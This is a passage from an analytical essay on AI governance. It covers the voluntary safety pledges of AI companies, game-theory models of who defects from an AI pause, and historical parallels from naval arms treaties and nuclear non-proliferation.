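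Progress since then has been mostly procedural. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its officials met the six companies and agreed the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
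|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The wording on boards is also softer than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. No company can be late under the Accord before the end of December 2026. After that, outsiders will at least be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, which they could not judge while the text had no dates.

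### Late and thin compliance with the Seoul commitments

In the Seoul commitments, made at a summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. Four more joined later. Each company was to set out what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

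xAI is a clear example of a laggard. It published a draft in time for Paris, but the draft applied only to future models, and xAI said that a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that the date had passed. The final version appeared in August.

Google's case is more disputed. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul promise to be open about risks and testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

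*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve of the 20 companies had published by then, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by copying each other. Hardly any of the frameworks gave a numerical limit for acceptable risk or said which capabilities would make the company pause development. Without such a trigger, a promise to pause is nearly unenforceable, because nobody can show when it applies.

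The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts marks them on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got D. Alibaba came last with D−. No company scored above a D for planning against existential risk.

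These grades don't measure compliance. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they can't have fallen short of them, although both joined a separate Chinese set of safety commitments in December 2024. Such indices also depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate a secretive company and overrate one with a good policy department.

The same caution applies to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025), which scored 16 companies on pledges made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting *model weights*, the files that contain a trained model, though some of them may guard their weights carefully without disclosing it.

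Most of these laggards seem unwilling rather than unable to comply. A few people can write and publish a safety framework in a few months, and a company that spends billions of dollars on chips can spare them, so a missed date reflects its priorities. Stating the exact point at which a model becomes too dangerous is harder, because the science of testing is immature. Better shared tests might help more with that than criticism would.

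### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies wrote exceptions into their frameworks that depend on what other developers do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made its adoption of some measures depend partly on what the rest of the field did.

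The Seoul text contains no such exception. But it lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company could argue that its rivals' behaviour affects which risks are tolerable.

Anthropic defended its clause by arguing that once a rival has released a dangerous system, one more adds little risk. The clause is reasonable for misuse but much harder to defend for loss of control. Suppose a model without safeguards gives terrorists a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second such model might raise the chance only to 11%, because the terrorists already have what they need. But if each model has an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is 19%, so the second company nearly doubles the danger.

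The clause also gives outsiders a good deal of influence. If three companies each keep a costly safeguard only if everyone else does, a fourth that never promised anything can release all three from their promises by going without it. The clause won't do much to deter the fourth company either. A company that thinks the danger is small doesn't mind if its competitors become less careful, and might even prefer it, since they would then have less reason to criticise.

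Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping a promise it had held to since 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Its new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

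Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in its policy document that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research on the best models.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read an early draft and took the change as evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. Kaplan's argument does not really address this concern. Competition may justify moving a threshold, but a company could still publish where the threshold would have been and disclose when it crossed that point.

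Anthropic's reason is stronger if only the most capable system is dangerous, because then it makes sense to bind only the leader, and a pause by a follower achieves nothing. But the company decides for itself whether it is the leader. When two developers are nearly level, each can sincerely believe the other is ahead, and then neither has to slow down.

The change also reversed the default from caution to racing. When companies promise to keep their safeguards unless a rival abandons them, they all start out careful, and none may relax until one of them drops its safeguards. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do keeps racing until someone arranges a joint slowdown. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow together fit this position, as did his refusal to let the slowdown exceed the American lead. He therefore depended on two governments to arrange the slowdown,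 and neither wanted to.

### What the refusals suggest about motives

A party's stated reasons for rejecting an agreement are weak evidence of its motives, since a government that wants to win a race has a strong incentive to deny the danger. Comparing those reasons with what the same party accepted on another occasion helps. Meta complained of legal burdens in 2025 and then drafted an accord with no legal force, so its dislike of binding rules looks genuine. The US and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown but agreed to exchange views and report incidents. Each party accepted measures that did not affect its competitive position and rejected those that might.

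The motives otherwise differ. Trump said that the danger is a hoax and that the United States should keep its lead. Either belief would be enough for a refusal, and better evidence of danger would remove only the first. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies regard the companies' warnings as self-serving, so evidence from Anthropic or OpenAI may persuade him least of all. Publicly, China admits the danger but objects to who would write the rules and who would benefit. Offering Beijing a bigger role in writing them might therefore achieve more than another warning.

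Anthropic is different again, because it believes in the danger and says it would accept restraint if others did too. If it is sincere, it needs reliable evidence that its rivals are holding back. Sacks suspects that the company only wants rules that favour it, and this is hard to refute while nobody has offered it a mutual slowdown.

Hardly anyone in this record was free riding in the strict sense, because the agreements so far have produced very little restraint for outsiders to benefit from. Anthropic's pledge to stop training could have harmed its maker more than any other promise here. Anthropic dropped it because it did not expect its competitors to stop as well.

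## Do followers gain more from defecting than leaders do?

Anthropic fears that careful developers would stop while the rest kept going, and states have a similar fear. The leader worries that a follower will use a pause to overtake it, and the follower worries that the leader will use one to stay ahead. Either side might cheat. Since inspectors can't watch everything and rewards cost money, it matters which side has more to gain from cheating.

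### What a cheat has to weigh

A *breakout* is an advance in breach of an agreement that succeeds before the others respond. A country considering one has to compare three outcomes: the attempt succeeds, the others catch it in time and resume development in an open race, or the country doesn't try and everyone keeps the agreement. The size of the prize alone doesn't settle the matter, because a country that gets little from the agreement may gamble on a smaller prize than a country that does well out of it.

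The economist Li Gan puts numbers on these outcomes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the outcome of the AI race is worth another 4. Unless one country breaks out, the two share that control. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out everything of value for both. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A country's payoffs are then:

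- **Both keep the agreement:** 0.9 × (1 + 4 × its share of control) − 0.2
- **Open race:** 0.6 × (1 + 4 × its share of control) − 0.8
- **Successful breakout:** 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

In Gan's main example each country has half of the control, so both are equally tempted. But a country with a head start would probably end up with more than half. If the leader would hold 55%, the payoffs are these:

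| | Leader (55%) | Follower (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 0.9 × 3.2 − 0.2 = 2.68 | 0.9 × 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.32 |
| Open race | 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 = 1.12 | 0.6 × 2.8 − 0.8 = 0.88 |
| Successful breakout | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Breakout minus agreement | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Breakout minus open race | 2.08 | 2.32 |
| Agreement minus open race | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The follower gains more from a breakout on either comparison and loses less if the agreement collapses. Gan combines these differences in a temptation index, ln((breakout − race) ÷ (agreement − race)). The index is ln(2.32 ÷ 1.44) = 0.48 for the follower and ln(2.08 ÷ 1.56) = 0.29 for the leader.

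By the same numbers, cheating is worthwhile for the leader only if its chance of success is above 75% (1.56 ÷ 2.08), while the follower needs only a 62% chance (1.44 ÷ 2.32). Inspectors could therefore deter the leader by catching 25% of breaches in time, but they would have to catch 38% to deter the follower.

The follower is more tempted to defect because a breakout is worth the same to both countries, but the leader does better than the follower without one. The bigger the lead, the more their temptations differ. If the leader would hold 60% of control without a breakout, the follower's index rises to 0.57 and the leader's falls to 0.19. Above about 69%, the leader would not cheat even if it were certain to succeed, because cheating would double the risk of catastrophe to win control it mostly has already. If the leader would end up with less than half, perhaps because the follower is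 better at turning AI into military power, the leader is more tempted than the follower.

All these inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The direction of the result is more robust than the numbers, because if the two countries differ only in their shares, the one with the smaller share is always more tempted to defect. But they could easily differ in other ways. For example, if the leader has done more safety research, advancing alone might carry an 11% risk of catastrophe for it instead of 20%. A successful breakout would then be worth 3.65 to the leader, its index would rise to 0.48, and it would be as tempted as the follower.

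### How much a breach improves the odds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) also find that the follower is harder to restrain, but for a different reason. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. In their first scenario, the winner takes everything, and racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5.

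Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both sides pause and a 98% chance if it races alone. The follower's chance rises from 10% to 33% if it races alone. The measure taken earlier from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is how much the first defector improves its chance of winning. The follower gains 23 percentage points and the leader gains 8, so by this measure the pause is far more vulnerable to defection by the follower.

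The follower also needs a greater fear of catastrophe than the leader does before it will pause. It pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. The leader will pause, even while the follower races, if it thinks a catastrophe would be about as bad as winning would be good. When both states' fears lie between those levels, the leader pauses and the follower keeps going, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If neither state is ahead, each will join a mutual pause once it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The model gives both states the same technology and the same risks, so the follower's reluctance comes from being behind.

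That assumption favors the follower, because a state with few chips might not be able to multiply its odds by 4.5, however hard it raced.

### When only the front-runner is dangerous

A racing follower is not necessarily a problem. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whose model of two firms appeared earlier in connection with the weakest link, there is an outcome in which the follower always races, the leader often pauses, and nobody is any less safe as a result. They call it the pacing equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own.)

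In this model, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster ends the profits of both. The follower adds nothing to the risk, so it has no reason to hold back. It also has a reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

Unlike the follower, the leader determines the risk. It may stop at once, or race a little further and then stop. If safety knowledge is very far behind, the leader races on because it would lose too much by waiting. Once the firms are level and safety knowledge has caught up, both advance only as fast as that knowledge does.

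Whether any of this happens depends on the *effective hazard*, which is roughly the rate of disaster the firms would face if they raced from a point where capability and safety were level. Suppose that each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the growth of its profits, each unit of its rival's subtracts 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that races then gains half a unit of capability per period over one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that races when its rival would race anyway adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to its own growth. These two numbers mark the boundaries between three regions:

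- **Hazard below 0.5.** The extra growth outweighs the danger even when both firms race. Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.
- **Hazard above 1.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never stops.

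In the middle region, a small difference in payoff can keep a leader racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader faces a rival that will never stop. Racing on is worth 0.3448 times the leader's current profit rate and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, so the leader races for a gain of 1.5%. It would pause instead if it expected the rival to slow down too once it caught up.

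On this account, an agreement need not bind the follower at all until it catches up. The leader has to let its lead shrink, which is awkward for politicians who want to preserve it.

Secrecy can make cheating slightly more profitable than restraint. Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a firm's new capability stays hidden until it deploys the system some time later. With the growth figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, each firm gets 0.40 times its starting profit rate if both pace from level positions, and 0.345 times in an open race. A firm that raced in secret and was never found out would get 0.417 times, but cheating doesn't pay if the hidden progress comes to light within 0.61 periods.

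Shorter delays in detection help only in that middle region. Neither firm will hold back when the hazard is low, however quickly it can see what the other is doing. When the hazard is high, pacing can last despite any delay, because the danger itself deters a firm from cheating even if its rival wouldn't notice.

The two firms start even in this version, so we can't use it to determine whether a leader or a follower gains more by hiding. But secrecy weakens the case for leaving a follower alone. A follower is harmless in the model only while it is behind, and a leader that can't see the follower's best system doesn't know when that will change.

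In Gan's model, the follower becomes dangerous well before it catches up with the leader, once it can build an AI that automates machine-learning engineering. It also accumulates safety knowledge at only half the leader's rate. In an all-out race, the probability of a catastrophe is 80%, with 67 points coming from the leader's systems and 13 from the follower's. If the leader alone slows down, using 5% of its compute on capabilities and 25% on safety research, the total falls to 41%, but the follower accounts for about three quarters of it. The leader has made its own systems safer, but by delaying the end of the race it has given a careless follower more time to cause an accident.

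These estimates assume that the danger from both countries ends when one completes the race. If the follower keeps going after the leader finishes, the risk with a slower leader is 86%. A country that shares this view of the risk can't ignore a follower's breach just because the follower is behind.

### Why the leader might gain more

The leader might need only a few months of secret work to complete the system that decides the race, whereas a follower has to catch up before it can win anything.

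A follower that relies on copying also slows down as it catches up, because copying is fastest when the gap is wide and stops when the gap closes. In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from techniques that spread from the leader. Once the gap closes, it has only its own research, which runs at 13% of the pace the leader could manage from the same position.

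In a hypothetical 36-month pause, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't react. The follower overtakes the paused leader after a year and stays ahead for the next two. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side finishes. That might be true of a lead in cyberattack, which could let the follower damage its rival's data centres, but it is less obviously true of a lead in drug discovery.

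This possibility can reverse the ranking in the table of payoffs. Suppose a follower that escapes detection has only an even chance of winning control and otherwise ends up in an open race. Cheating is then worth 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 2.04, less than the 2.32 it gets by keeping the agreement, so it would comply even without inspectors. A leader whose undetected breakout always succeeds would get 3.2 by cheating and 2.68 by complying, so it would cheat. The follower needs a smaller chance of success than the leader does to make cheating worthwhile, but its actual chance may be lower still.

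Copying can also make defection less necessary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, so it can't show which of two unequal ones gains more. In the model, the reward for racing alone is (½ − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), where *A* is the value of finishing first, *B* is the value of finishing second, and *x* is the chance that the country that holds back finishes first anyway. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the reward is 1.6. If the runner-up could cheaply copy the winner's system and *B* rose to 8, the reward would fall to 0.4. With a shared loss from catastrophe of 1, a country would race alone in the first case but not in the second. Abraham and colleagues list second-mover advantages and unequal payoffs among the extensions that could change their results.

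A leader may also find it easier to hide a breach. Based on the compute shares given earlier, a secret project using 5% of American compute would be as large as one using 36% of China's. A leader's secret work would also build on models it already has, and from outside it might look much like safety research on those models.

### What people did in an experimental race

The evidence so far comes from models whose authors chose the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people behave. Its payoffs appeared earlier as an example of rational corner-cutting. The 338 participants played online in pairs, each running a company developing a new technology.

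In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player's company one step, while an unsafe move advanced it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings. For someone who played unsafe throughout, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

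In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. They point out that only a winner or a tied player faces the setback. A player who finishes behind keeps its small earnings however recklessly it played, so the rules give a follower a very strong reason to take risks.

Suppose a race in the 90% version lasts nine rounds, which is the average. If one player makes a single unsafe move at the start and both play safe from then on, that player leads and can expect 99 points, while the follower ends up with 8.6. If the follower instead makes two unsafe moves later on and the leader stays safe, the follower wins the race and can expect 89 points, about 80 more. If the leader makes a second unsafe move and the follower stays safe, that lowers the leader's expected total by 10 points, to 89.

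Position had only a weak effect on behaviour, though with these incentives the effect should have been obvious. The researchers had preregistered two main hypotheses: that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The preregistered comparison covered only the 60% and 90% versions, where unsafe play was equally common. The researchers added the 10% version later.

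The finding about falling behind comes from an unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Among players who had just played safe against a safe rival, each extra step of lead was associated with roughly 25% lower odds of an unsafe move. The *p*-value, which is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if position made no difference, was 0.048 after adjusting for the player's first move and 0.113 without that adjustment. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, so the result meets that threshold only with the adjustment, and then only narrowly.

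The pattern also reversed among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to play unsafe again. These data therefore don't support a general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were more than 80% higher if the rival had just made one (*p*-values of 0.001 and 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each choice depends on everything that came before, so even this association does not isolate the effect of one move. Still, people seem to have paid more attention to what their rival had just done than to who was ahead.

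In an agreement, that would mean that a breach by either the leader or the follower is likely to provoke the other. But nobody in the experiment had promised anything, and the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides. The results from AI players are also inconclusive. Pham and colleagues found that the seven models they tested differed in how they responded to race position, and that some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game.

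### Japan and the naval limits

Governments faced this choice with real weapons in 1922, when the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty limiting their navies. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among the treaty's aims. The treaty set the ratio for the largest warships at 5 each for Britain and the United States to 3 for Japan. The historian William Braisted writes in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that American naval officers had insisted on such a margin over Japan after the First World War.

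A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan had long wanted seven-tenths of the American and British level, and it got this in most other categories. The Japanese government was keen to sign. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes a cabinet committed to conciliation abroad and saving money, and a movement at home that protested against the treaty.

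Four years later Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. Saito's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and considered it "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue. The exit was lawful and open. Cordell Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, replied for the United States that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

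Japan did offer an alternative. In a newspaper report of the time, *Full Security*, Saito said that Japan would scrap half its navy if all three powers accepted the same maximum. Britain and the United States would have had to give up more than Japan. If the common limit had been half of Japan's allowance, Japan would have gone from 3 to 1.5 on the treaty's scale, a cut of 50%. Britain and the United States would have gone from 5 to 1.5, a cut of 70%, and lost their entire advantage over Japan.

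They refused parity, and Japan walked out of the next conference, which had opened in London in December 1935. Japan was already planning the giant *Yamato*-class battleships. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March 1936, but it was powerless without Japan, Germany and Italy, according to *London Naval Treaties*.

The leaders were not very worried. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that American and British statesmen were sure they could beat Japan in an arms race, and the *Los Angeles Times* greeted the news with "So now for a naval race!" The historian Stephen Pelz later argued that the conference's failure began the race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

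The case fits the view that the country with the smaller share under an agreement leaves first. It also fits Gan's formulas in another way, because the leaders expected to do well in an open race and so had little reason to grant Japan parity to keep it in the agreement.

But being behind can't be the whole explanation. Japan had accepted much the same ratios in 1922 and 1930, and its position had not become worse by 1934. Its politics had changed, however, and the supporters of conciliation had lost ground. France had a smaller allowance of battleships than Japan and still signed in 1936. Leaders also cheated inside the treaty, as with the oversized American carriers mentioned earlier.

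Japan's departure is also weak evidence about secret breakouts. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the leaders had time to respond. They could be more relaxed about a follower's exit than they might be if the decisive weapon were a computer program.

### Which side should an agreement worry about?

The follower has more to gain from defecting if it could finish the race by itself. To do that, it would need enough chips and researchers of its own, or some way to exploit a brief lead before the other side recovered. Defecting is also more tempting if the agreement leaves the follower with a small share of the benefits, or if the follower thinks the danger is low.

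The leader has more to gain from defecting than the follower does if the follower depends on copying and would stall once it caught up, particularly if the leader is within months of a system that would decide the race. The leader is less tempted if its lead is so large that it expects to get most of what it wants anyway. The most worrying leader is therefore one whose lead is too small to feel safe but large enough to let it finish first.

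The United States may well be more tempted to defect than China, even though it leads. China's models are only months behind, but China has received about a seventh as much AI compute since 2022, so if it broke out of an agreement it might catch up and then struggle to win. The difficulty would depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured. Gan's figure of 81% is derived from an assumed lag and an assumed catch-up time. If Chinese companies could already do most of the work themselves, or if they obtained many more chips, China would be the more tempted to defect.

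Both sides have some reason to cheat, so an agreement that inspected only the follower could miss cheating by the leader. It would also confirm suspicions that many in China already have about the leader's motives. If only the most capable system is dangerous, however, the leader needs to be inspected first, and the follower only once it has nearly caught up.

The terms of the agreement can also change the temptation to cheat. With the payoffs in the table, the follower cheats if its chance of success is above 62%, and the leader if its chance is above 75%. If the leader gave the follower 0.14 of the 2.68 it gets from the agreement, or about 5%, for as long as both complied, the threshold would be 68% for both. Inspectors would then need to catch 32% of breaches in time instead of 38%.

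## What brought nuclear holdouts into line, and what failed?

Followers are easier to keep in an agreement that gives them benefits for staying behind. The largest attempt at this kind of trade is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check that nobody diverts material to a bomb. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

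About 190 states have accepted these terms. Most of them never wanted a bomb, so the treaty required little of them by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth. The informative cases are the two or three dozen states that at some point explored building a bomb.

The promises of peaceful nuclear help and disarmament have both had problems. India made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Since 1972, states that received international help with the nuclear fuel cycle have been more likely to seek weapons, though this may be partly because states already considering a bomb ask for such help. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but none of the five recognized nuclear powers has given up its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

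### The four states outside

| State | Position on the treaty | First nuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| India | Never signed | 1974 |
| Pakistan | Never signed | 1998 |
| Israel | Never signed | None acknowledged |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its exit in 2003 | 2006 |

Help with power reactors did nothing to ease the holdouts' security fears. India feared China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, and also resented a treaty that let others keep their bombs. Pakistan feared India. Israel, which most analysts believe had a weapon by the late 1960s, had hostile neighbours.

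Penalties also failed to make India and Pakistan give up their weapons. American law requires the president to impose certain sanctions, according to a guide from the Carnegie Endowment (2023). One of these, the Glenn Amendment, cuts off a wide range of aid and trade, and it applied to both countries after their nuclear tests in 1998. Both kept their weapons, and within about three years the United States had lifted most of the penalties, partly because it needed Pakistan's help after the attacks of September 2001.

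Israel escaped such penalties altogether. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes how the United States, when it had failed to stop a country from getting the bomb, tried instead to limit the new arsenal or keep it out of sight. That approach may have calmed Israel's neighbours, but it also showed that a friend of the United States could stay outside the treaty with few consequences.

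### Threatening to abandon an ally

The United States did much better with allies that had not finished a bomb. In 1971 it withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a secret weapons programme and arranging to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that they might block financing for a power reactor and that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the purchase of the French plant in January 1976.

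Reassurance also seems to have mattered, since the remaining American troops stayed in South Korea. South Korean interest in a bomb revived when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground troops, and he suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970, so its secret nuclear weapons work made it a potential defector rather than a holdout. It depended on the United States for arms and reactor fuel. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, Taiwan promised to stop the work, but later resumed it. In January 1988 the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear institute fled to the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut its research reactor. Taiwan's president died the same month, which may have made it easier for his successor to agree, but the successor was still facing a demand from the only country that could protect the island from China.

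American protection was not enough by itself to end West Germany's pursuit of the bomb. Gerzhoy (2015) examined the case from 1954 to 1969 in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* and concluded that, to keep an ally from building nuclear weapons, a powerful state may have to threaten to leave it undefended as well as guarantee its security. A prominent theory holds that the guarantee can be sufficient.

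Suppose, for example, that American protection is worth 10 to an ally and a bomb of its own is worth another 4. If the protection is unconditional, the ally has 14 with a bomb and 10 without, so it builds one. If the protection ends when the ally builds a bomb, it has 4 with the bomb and 10 without, so it doesn't build one. The threat works only because the ally has something valuable to lose. Threatening to withdraw protection whether or not the ally builds a bomb would give it more reason to build one.

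West Germany is a single case, and its signing of the NPT has another plausible explanation. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc and signed the treaty within weeks. American pressure may have restrained the nuclear programme until then, but the change of government better explains when West Germany signed.

### The sanctions nobody had to impose

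Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that most of the successes of sanctions are states that never started a nuclear programme. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before starting one, so the states with most to lose never start, and only the least vulnerable are sanctioned. The record of sanctions therefore looks poor if one counts only the sanctioned countries.

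Imagine ten states that want a bomb. Eight depend on American trade and protection, and two don't. If nobody expects sanctions, all ten start a programme. If the threat of sanctions is credible, the eight don't start one, while the other two go ahead and are sanctioned. Someone studying only the sanctions that were imposed would find two attempts and no successes, although the threat had prevented eight programmes.

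Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether American sanctions curb nuclear proliferation, using a new dataset of those sanctions, a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States became less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions did not stop programmes already under way. Miller notes that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

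South Korea and Taiwan look like exceptions because both gave up nuclear weapons programmes they had already started. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), explains that sanctions can halt a programme if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of being punished. Both countries started before the American threat of sanctions was well established. A state that starts today knows about the sanctions and has presumably decided that it can bear them.

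The countries that sold nuclear equipment also began to coordinate their export controls in the 1970s, after India's test. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, critics raised these controls and the Soviet Union's role. Julia MacDonald, another contributor, still found the book's emphasis on sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing. Export controls hinder any country that has to import equipment, so they don't explain why dependence on the United States made a difference. A harder problem is that dependent countries often enjoy American protection, which reduces their need for a bomb. But many of them had that protection before the 1970s too, so it doesn't easily explain the change over time.

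US threats were not consistently credible, even after Congress acted. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then restored it on a large scale in 1981 because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan continued enriching uranium while it received the aid.

### Buying out an inheritance

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, more than any country except Russia and the United States. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 and Belarus 81. All three agreed in 1992 to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, but Ukraine bargained over the terms for two more years.

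Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for money, fuel and security pledges. Under a deal of January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States provided at least $175 million for dismantling. That December, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, pledging to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar pledges. Ukraine had wanted a guarantee that others would defend it, but the United States offered only "assurances", which did not oblige anyone to do so. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

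The payments helped, but these weapons were unusually cheap to buy. Moscow still held the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the warheads and maintain them. Its economy was also collapsing, and it needed Western recognition and loans. The same package probably would not have persuaded a government that had built its own bombs and could fire them.

### South Africa disarms itself

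South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed soon after taking office in 1989, without negotiating a deal with any foreign power. He brought the country into the NPT in 1991 and publicly disclosed the weapons program in 1993.

Sanctions can't be the main explanation, because South Africa built the bombs while under an arms embargo and growing economic pressure. The country's situation had changed by the time it gave them up. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end apartheid and South Africa's isolation. Some suspect that his government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government. The dates fit both accounts, and neither offers much help to an outside coalition, except that a holdout may change its mind after an election or a peace settlement, so it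 is useful to have a membership ready for it.

### Deals with adversaries

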